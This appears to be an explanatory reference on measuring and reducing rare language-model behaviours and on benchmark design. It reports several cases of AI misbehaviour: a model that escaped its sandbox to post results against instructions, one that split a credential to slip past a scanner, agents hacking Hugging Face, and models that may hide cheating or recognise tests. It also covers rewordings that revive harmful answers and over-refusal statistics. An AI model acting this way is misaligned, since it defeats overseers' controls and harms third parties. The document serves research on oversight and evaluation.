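The method can also miss harmful answers of a kind that the unsafe version rarely gives. Such an answer would get a huge weight if it appeared, so the estimate is right on average over many runs, but a developer who runs the method once would probably get a figure that is too low. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. The team tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

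### Searching for steadily worse responses

RareTrap only requires sending prompts and reading responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first define a reference distribution, a fixed rule for generating random prompts. They draw 200 random numbers and use a second model's vocabulary to turn them into a string of 40 tokens.

The search then proceeds as follows:

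1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the model and score how severe each response is.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accept a change only if the response is still at least as severe as the cutoff.
4. Repeat with the new set of 1,000 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.

Each round covers the worst tenth of the previous one, so the probabilities multiply. In one run, the target was extremely repetitive text from Qwen3-14B. After three rounds of selection, 41% of the responses were repetitive enough to count, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000. The run used 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with that many queries would have found one or two examples.

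Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings and compared it with plain sampling. In every setting, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. The researchers make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The estimates depend heavily on the reference distribution from which the prompts are drawn. Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to all 200 of its initial prompts, but these prompts were odd strings of tokens, unlike most questions people ask. Using a different model's vocabulary to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The paper says its figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". They are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

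RareTrap has been tested only on excessive length and repetition, which come in degrees. A search like this would struggle with a model that behaves perfectly until it sees one particular phrase, because no prompt would seem closer to the target than any other. Wu and Hilton recognised this weakness in all methods that must find an example of the rare behaviour. They hope that estimates based on a model's internal activations could avoid it, although these did worse in their experiments. They are also interested in these estimates because the work might lead to new ways of making rare behaviour rarer, whereas importance sampling leads back to the standard approach of finding bad examples and training on them.

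### Removed or only suppressed?

A behaviour is suppressed if it has become rare on ordinary prompts but returns when people reword their requests or train the model further. It is removed if it does not return even then. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost every possible response at least a tiny probability. A practical measure of how fully a behaviour has been removed is how much effort it takes to bring it back.

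Rewording a request is sometimes enough to bring back a harmful behaviour that seems to have gone. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The other rewordings had smaller effects, but a developer who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the behaviour had practically gone.

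The team also successfully used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. They appear to have divided the rewordings at random, which would put versions of the same request in both groups. Predicting the response to an entirely new request would be harder.

Further training is a tougher test of whether a behaviour has gone. A few hundred steps can often undo safeguards added after pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues' models, whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove dangerous knowledge, resisted for up to 10,000 steps. On this measure, filtering came much closer to removing the knowledge than the later safeguards, which suppressed it.

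But further training can also teach a model a new behaviour, so a fair test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour being tested. If the treated model shows it after 50 examples and the comparison model needs 5,000, the treated model had probably kept most of what the behaviour requires. If neither shows it, the further training may have been too weak. Jones and colleagues warn that searches for rare behaviour can miss real risks or find cases too unlikely ever to occur in use.

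A behaviour that stops appearing after recursive training may be gone, or the model may still be capable of it. If developers keep training the same model on its own output, it may retain abilities that never appear in the new data. A new model trained from scratch on generated text would be more like one trained on filtered data, because it would never see the missing material. Most recursive-training experiments counted outputs and did not try to bring lost behaviours back, so they can't show whether the models were still capable of them.

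A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to avoid covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that rare but serious failures remained and that the models may have become better at spotting tests. If so, the rate in ordinary use could be higher than the measured rate, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

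### When an incident is a warning

Developers discover some behaviours only when a model misbehaves in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. The company gave some staff monitored access, and the model did things that existing tests had not caught.

In one case, staff told the model to post the results of a programming contest only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to block outside access) and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

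In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the full credential never passed through the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

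OpenAI was assessing its own work, and the replays could not reproduce the original events exactly. The assessment is still good evidence that incidents can be informative. OpenAI knew about these failures because they happened, and it would have had no reason to build the new monitor if the model had stopped producing them for unrelated reasons.

Incidents can also prompt developers to accept delays and expenses they might otherwise avoid. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and extended its monitoring to more activity involving tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Early evidence of the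 hacking abilities of Astra, OpenAI's next model, also contributed to these decisions.

The Hugging Face attack also shows the limits of learning from incidents, because the lessons from earlier failures did not prevent it and it harmed another company. An incident is most useful as a warning when the damage is small and someone is watching. A model that explains how to make nerve agents is too dangerous to tolerate for the sake of learning from its mistakes.

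### Training away only what people can see

Removing visible misbehaviour usually reduces harm, but it can reduce the evidence of harm faster than the harm itself. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks in every million. In 80 of them it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), and in the other 20 it does not. A developer penalises the cases where the model states its intention until only four per million remain. The table shows two possible results.

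| Cheating per million tasks | Before | Silent cases unchanged | 30 stated cases become silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the reasoning | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Silent | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 54 |
| Share stated | 80% | 17% | 7% |

Cheating falls in both scenarios, which is a benefit. But a developer who counts only the stated cases would see a fall of 95%, when the true fall was 76% or 46%. The remaining cheating would also be harder to find and investigate. Similarly, disagreement between sampled answers can disappear, which removes the usual warning that an answer is wrong.

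The incident with the access credential shows how stated intentions can help investigators. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. If it had learned to leave this out, investigators would have had to work out its purpose from a series of ordinary-looking steps.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for the evidence of safety that developers should assemble before continuing a major training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If a grader lowered the score because the chain of thought admitted cheating, training could teach the model to cheat without admitting it. The guidelines also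 recommend penalising cheating, which a grader can still do when it sees only the actions and results. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert staff.

OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. It argued that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little damage, though deliberate and repeated penalties could have a larger effect.

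Hiding the reasoning from graders also does not remove every pressure on it. If developers discard each training run in which a monitor finds suspicious reasoning, they favour models whose reasoning looks innocent, whether or not those models behave better. Filtering transcripts with suspicious reasoning out of the next model's training data has the same effect. Cheating that the reasoning does not mention would pass the filter and become a larger share of the cheating that remains.

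Developers can reduce both risks by measuring how much their monitors miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company evaluates, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. One way is to create tasks in which investigators can detect cheating without reading the reasoning, then count how often the monitor catches it. If the model mentions cheating in its reasoning less often and the monitor still catches the same share of known cases, the model has probably improved. If the monitor catches a smaller share, part of the apparent improvement may be concealment.

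Developers can reserve some incidents for testing instead of training on them. A model trained on every known failure may learn to avoid only those failures, so passing a test built from them is weak evidence that it will avoid others. Keeping a copy of the earlier model also helps, because investigators can study its visible failures in isolation after the released model stops producing them.

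## What should a benchmark count as loss and what as improvement?

Evaluators need to decide which rare behaviours should become rarer before they measure what has changed. Otherwise they might use a benchmark that rewards variety, which penalises a model for no longer insulting people, or one that counts only toxic outputs, which can't detect that a model has stopped warning people about danger.

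The scoring scheme below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it yet.

### Four classes of rare behaviour

| Class | Examples | What a fall means |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outputs | Threats, instructions for making a nerve agent | Improvement |
| Required responses | Refusing a dangerous request, warning that two medicines interact, giving a correct but unusual diagnosis | Loss |
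| Reasonable views | An argument for or against a disputed policy | Loss if the model can no longer give the view on request |
| Other variety | Metaphors, jokes, names for a horse | Neither |

For each class, evaluators report the rate before and after training, with an interval that reflects how much they tested. They calculate each rate only over the prompts where the behaviour matters. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model that used to refuse all of these now refuses half. As a share of all responses, these refusals have fallen only from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is easy to overlook.

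Required responses include help with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Evaluators should measure both what a model does by default and what people can get it to do. The default matters most for required responses, because someone who doesn't know that two medicines interact won't think to ask for a warning. Both matter for prohibited outputs, because ordinary users see the default and attackers look for ways around it.

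For reasonable views, the main test is whether the model can give the view on request. Suppose a model used to mention an argument against a popular policy in 12% of its answers about that policy and now does so in 3%. If it can still make the argument well when asked, evaluators would report the change in frequency but record no loss. They would record a loss if the model used to make the argument well in 48 of 50 attempts when asked and now does so in only 20.

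### A tenfold gain that could be a loss

Suppose evaluators give a model the same million prompts before and after a round of training. A thousand of the prompts are hazardous, meaning a good answer must include a warning. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outputs, all prompts | 100 (81–122) | 10 (5–18) |
| Correct warnings, hazardous prompts | 90% (88–92%) | 70% (67–73%) |
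| Missed warnings, hazardous prompts | 100 | 300 |

A toxicity score would show a tenfold improvement. But the model now produces 90 fewer prohibited outputs and misses 200 more warnings. If H is the harm from an average prohibited output and W is the harm from an average missed warning, the change is a net benefit only if

90 · H > 200 · W, so H / W > 200/90 ≈ 2.2

The training made the model safer overall only if a prohibited output is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed warning. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the 95% interval for this break-even ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.0. Someone who thinks a prohibited output is five times as bad can therefore call the change an improvement, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad can call it a loss. For someone who puts the ratio at 2.5, the test was too small to determine which it was.

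The problem would barely show in an overall success rate. If no response fails in both ways, total failures rise from 200 to 310, but the share of prompts without a failure falls only from 99.98% to 99.97%.

The break-even figure also depends on how common hazardous prompts are. If they made up 1 prompt in 10,000, the same fall in the warning rate would mean 20 more missed warnings, and the break-even figure would be 0.22. At 1 prompt in 100, the break-even figure would be 22. The same training could therefore make a model safer in a story-writing app and more dangerous in a pharmacy's chatbot. If a benchmark reports the warning rate for hazardous prompts alone, each operator can do this calculation for its own users.

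Average harm can mislead too. Suppose 95 of the original 100 prohibited outputs were insults and 5 were workable instructions for a weapon. If the 10 that remain are 5 insults and the same 5 sets of instructions, the most serious danger hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore count prohibited outputs separately by severity. If a response both omits a warning and gives prohibited instructions, they should count it only once in the total.

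### When is it good to get the same answer every time?

Most research on narrowing treats variety as desirable. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that its value depends on the task. The paper sorts tasks into eight types and, for each type, defines what counts as a meaningful difference between two responses.

A question with one correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, should get the same answer every time. A maths problem should have a consistent answer, though the method can vary. Two stories written for the same prompt should differ in plot or setting, not just in wording. Answers to a history question can take different factual perspectives, but a model that varied the events themselves would misinform people.

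Jain and colleagues tested five models on 344 prompts, with five responses to each. When the instructions simply asked for diversity, the models gave an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. When the instructions described the kind of variety that suited the task, the three commercial models consistently gave one answer. The number of methods for maths problems rose to two or three, and creative responses became more varied.

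They also asked 22 people to judge whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. AI judges that knew the task type agreed closely with the majority view, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a standard measure of distance in meaning. The study covered only 105 pairs, and it left out maths problems because the annotators weren't proficient enough. Evaluators would face the same difficulty with unusual diagnoses, which only specialists could judge.

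This is the closest existing work to a rule for when variety is good, but it concerns whether variety is useful, which is not always the same as whether it is safe. In the taxonomy's advice category, different views count as desirable. First-aid questions could easily be placed there, even though they call for a consistent answer. In the scheme proposed here, the task types are most useful within the class of other variety, where they can show whether a change makes the model more or less useful without affecting the safety score.

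### What existing benchmarks reward

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, built a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, such as requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier groups answers that would be equally useful to someone who had already seen one of them. The number of groups measures variety. A second score combines variety with quality:

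utility = (1 − c)/(1 − cᵏ) · Σ cⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and c is the chance that the user asks for another, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. The quality of answer i is uᵢ, from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer belongs to a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one.

The small model Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, with 6.7 groups on average, but its utility was only 2.8. Gemma 2 2B had fewer groups, 5.7, but a utility of 4.6. Counting quality therefore prevents a model from scoring high just by producing many different bad answers.

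The formula would still give the wrong result for an emergency. If a model gave perfect first-aid instructions ten times, only the first answer would count, and the utility would be 2.2. Ten different sets of mediocre instructions, each with a quality of 5, would have a utility of 5. NoveltyBench avoids this problem by choosing prompts that call for variety, so the mistake would be to use its score as a general measure of safety. Zhang and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't address how much variety users want, and that consistency is crucial in fields such as healthcare.

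Infinity-Chat, the collection behind the "hivemind" study by Jiang and colleagues, has a similar scope. It contains 26,070 open-ended requests that people made to a chatbot. The team started with non-toxic English requests of 15 to 200 characters and removed those with a single correct answer. It includes no set of dangerous requests. Both benchmarks therefore leave out most of the prompts needed to measure prohibited outputs and required responses.

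Tests of over-refusal fill part of this gap. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process but refuse to explain how to kill a person. Llama 2 with its original instructions from Meta fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Mistral 7B without safety instructions refused almost none of them, but it complied with even the most unsafe requests. Testing with only the safe prompts or only the unsafe ones would have given a misleading picture of one of these models.

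*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 80,000 safe prompts, with a harder set of about 1,000, because newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. It also included 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). A score based only on refusals of toxic prompts would therefore often reward models for being unhelpful.

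Both tests rightly count refusals as good for dangerous requests and bad for harmless ones. But both used a temperature of zero, which gives only the model's most likely answer. If we treat refusing as a single choice, a model that would refuse a dangerous request 99% of the time gets the same score as one that would refuse it 51% of the time. Training could make dangerous answers about 50 times as common without changing the score. This limitation is common. Zhang and colleagues looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged models on a single answer.

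One available measure for reasonable views is the OvertonScore, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed in a study with 1,208 participants. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes it as the proportion of the perspectives within the Overton window that a response includes. The paper objects that adding perspectives always improves the score, even though longer answers are harder to read and adding one group's view may reduce another group's approval. Including more views is also different from being neutral, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models with higher OvertonScores tend to be somewhat less politically neutral.

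These problems are a good reason to test whether a model can give each view on request, without requiring it to fit them all into one answer. Changes in what a model says by default need a separate measure. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) offers one that tracks which topics a model raises on an issue and how prominent each becomes. This measure would detect a change if a model still mentioned a topic but only a tenth as often.

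*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring gains and losses from a model's own development. It tests AI agents that revise their own instructions, memory or tools after completing tasks. It gives each agent later tasks that the agent could complete safely, then compares it with a copy that had not revised anything. The revised agents completed 47% of these tasks, compared with 36% for the copies, but they behaved unsafely in 44% of the tasks, compared with none for the copies.

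The contrast in safety is exaggerated, because the researchers searched for tests that the copies passed and the revised agents failed. Across all the versions of the tests they tried, the revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the search for failures influenced those versions too. The agents' underlying models did not change, so the benchmark does not measure the effects of recursive training.

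| Benchmark | What it covers | What it treats as better |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Requests with many good answers | More distinct, good answers |
| Infinity-Chat | Open-ended requests that are not toxic | Less similar answers |
| XSTest | Safe prompts and unsafe contrasts | Helping with the former and refusing the latter |
| OR-Bench | Safe prompts that models tend to refuse, plus toxic ones | The same |
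| OvertonScore | Views on disputed questions | More of the listed views |
| SEABench | Personal-assistant tasks before and after an agent revises itself | More tasks completed, fewer safety failures |

None of the benchmarks compared here classifies changes in rare behaviours as improvements or losses. Some reward all variety, while others distinguish good from bad behaviour but do not measure how rare each behaviour has become. Evaluators could still build much of the proposed scheme from these benchmarks. For example, they could sample many responses to each XSTest prompt at a normal temperature and compare the refusal rates before and after training.

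### Was it recursion, chance or selection?

Any further training can damage a model, even if all the data comes from people, so a difference between two versions of a model does not show what caused it. Evaluators also need a control model trained on human text for the same number of rounds, with the same amount of data. If correct warnings fall from 90% to 70% in the recursive model and to 84% in the control, then about 6 points of the loss come from retraining in general and 14 from using generated text. Proskurina and colleagues used a control like this in their study of gender bias.

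Evaluators need several replicate lineages to tell drift from selection. These are chains of models that start from the same model and follow the same procedure but use different random samples. Drift makes some lineages lose a behaviour and others show it more often, while selection changes its frequency in the same direction across lineages.

The size of the spread is predictable in the simple model of drift used earlier. If a behaviour has frequency p and each round uses M samples, the standard deviation between lineages after t rounds is approximately

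√(t · p(1 − p)/M)

as long as t is much smaller than M. For a warning that appears in 1% of 10,000 samples, this is about 0.3 percentage points after ten rounds. A single lineage in which the rate fell to 0.7% would be unremarkable, since chance alone would take about one lineage in six that low. But if ten lineages averaged 0.7%, the average would be about three standard errors below 1%, which would be strong evidence of selection.

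The lineages must separate from the first round. If they all train on the same initial batch of generated text, any behaviour missing from that batch by chance will disappear from all of them, and the loss will look like selection. The test also adds some spread, because each measured rate comes from a limited number of responses. Evaluators should subtract this spread before attributing the rest to drift.

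A shift shared across lineages has a systematic cause, which could be a filter, a low temperature or a limit on what the network can learn. Running another set of lineages without the filter would show how much the filter contributed.

Lineages that differ in more than their random samples can't serve as replicates. The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, for example, learned from different data and by different methods. True replicates are expensive. Ten recursive lineages and ten human-data controls, each trained for ten rounds, would require 200 training runs, which is realistic for small models but not for the largest ones. A developer of a large model could instead repeat just the last stage of post-training, which would measure the effect of chance in that stage but not in earlier ones.

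Finally, evaluators should check whether lost behaviour returns when they ask for it. Zhang and colleagues found that three leading models gave much less varied answers than eight human writers did. When they showed each model its previous answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the writers' variety. Much of the variety missing from their default answers was therefore still available, but users had to ask for it repeatedly.

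An apparent recovery can also be superficial. In their re-analysis of the hivemind study, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the answers' range of meaning rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. A test of whether a view or warning has returned should therefore look for that specific content rather than for greater variety in general.

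### Who assigns the classes?

A developer that assigns the classes after seeing the results could move an awkward loss into the "other variety" class, where it would not affect the score. Publishing the classes before training would prevent this. But people could still honestly disagree about whether a model should, for example, explain how to inject heroin more safely. Some would prohibit the explanation, while others would require it because it can prevent infections and deaths.

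Evaluators can calculate the result both ways to show how much it depends on the disputed cases. Suppose that 40 of the 100 prohibited outputs in the worked example were explanations of this kind, and that all 40 disappeared after training. If we count them as required responses, the number of prohibited outputs falls by 50, from 60 to 10, and the model gives 240 fewer required responses. The break-even figure rises from 2.2 to 4.8.

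Human panels would have to settle the hardest cases, but AI models would probably do most of the sorting. They make mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, commercial models identified the task type correctly about 85% of the time and open-weight models only about half the time. Cui and colleagues used a panel of three AI models to remove toxic prompts from OR-Bench's safe set. On their assumptions, up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed, or about 1,450 of the 80,000, would still be toxic. A model that correctly refused one of these would lose marks. The share could be higher in the hard set, which Cui and colleagues built from prompts that several leading models had refused.

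The list of reasonable views can also be incomplete. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises evaluators to report who supplied and validated the views and suggests that the list could differ between groups of people.

### When context changes the class

The same words can be prohibited in one setting and required in another. A slur is abuse when a model directs it at a user, but a moderator may need the model to explain what it means. A benchmark therefore has to classify each response together with its prompt and setting, not just the text. A filter that only searches for offensive words would record an improvement if a model stopped explaining slurs to moderators.

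SEABench includes many cases in which behaviour that helps with one task could cause harm in another. In its simulated workspace, an agent may need to use someone's insurance and medical records to prepare for a doctor's appointment. If their employer later asks for information, sharing the same records would violate the person's privacy. An agent that had learned to be thorough in the first task could cause harm in the second by sharing them.

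Evaluators can't list every context, so the scheme will work best for behaviours whose class rarely changes with context. For other behaviours, they could test matched pairs of prompts, as XSTest does, that differ only in the detail that changes the right response. If a model's behaviour changes in the same way on both prompts, the model is probably reacting to the words rather than the context.

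### Behaviours that nobody listed

A list made in advance will miss some of what training removes. To look for unlisted losses, evaluators can draw responses from the old model and calculate how much less likely the new model is to give each one:

log p_old(y | x) − log p_new(y | x)

The responses with the largest differences are those that training suppressed most. Longer responses tend to have larger differences, so evaluators should divide each difference by the number of tokens in the response. People can then read the responses with the largest per-token differences and classify them. Many will be trivial variations in wording, but some may be warnings or correct answers that nobody thought to include.

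The same calculation in reverse, using responses from the new model, can reveal new behaviours. This matters because Shumailov and colleagues found that recursive training can create strange outputs as well as remove old ones.

This search requires access to both models' probabilities and will miss anything too rare to appear in the sample, but it can still give a useful estimate of what the list left out. If people read 300 randomly chosen heavily suppressed responses and find no required ones, required responses probably make up less than about 1% of the rest.

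### Why not use a single score?

A weighted total would give a company a yes-or-no answer on whether to release a model. But the weights depend on a judgement about which harms matter most, and readers can't see that judgement from the total alone. If the company publishes its weights and the separate rates, a hospital that cares more about missed warnings can recalculate the total with its own weights.

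A benchmark can avoid weighting the classes by counting a change as an improvement only if at least one class gets better and none gets worse. The change in the worked example fails this test because of the missed warnings. However, a developer could pass it by using too few prompts. With only 50 hazardous prompts, a fall in correct warnings from 90% to 80% could be due to chance, so the developer could claim that nothing had got worse.

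To prevent this, evaluators can set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the test to rule out a larger one. If the limit is 2 percentage points and the model gives correct warnings about 90% of the time, the test would need around 1,700 hazardous prompts, even if the measured rate did not fall. A developer that tested only 50 prompts would then fail to show that the model was safe, instead of benefiting from the uncertainty.
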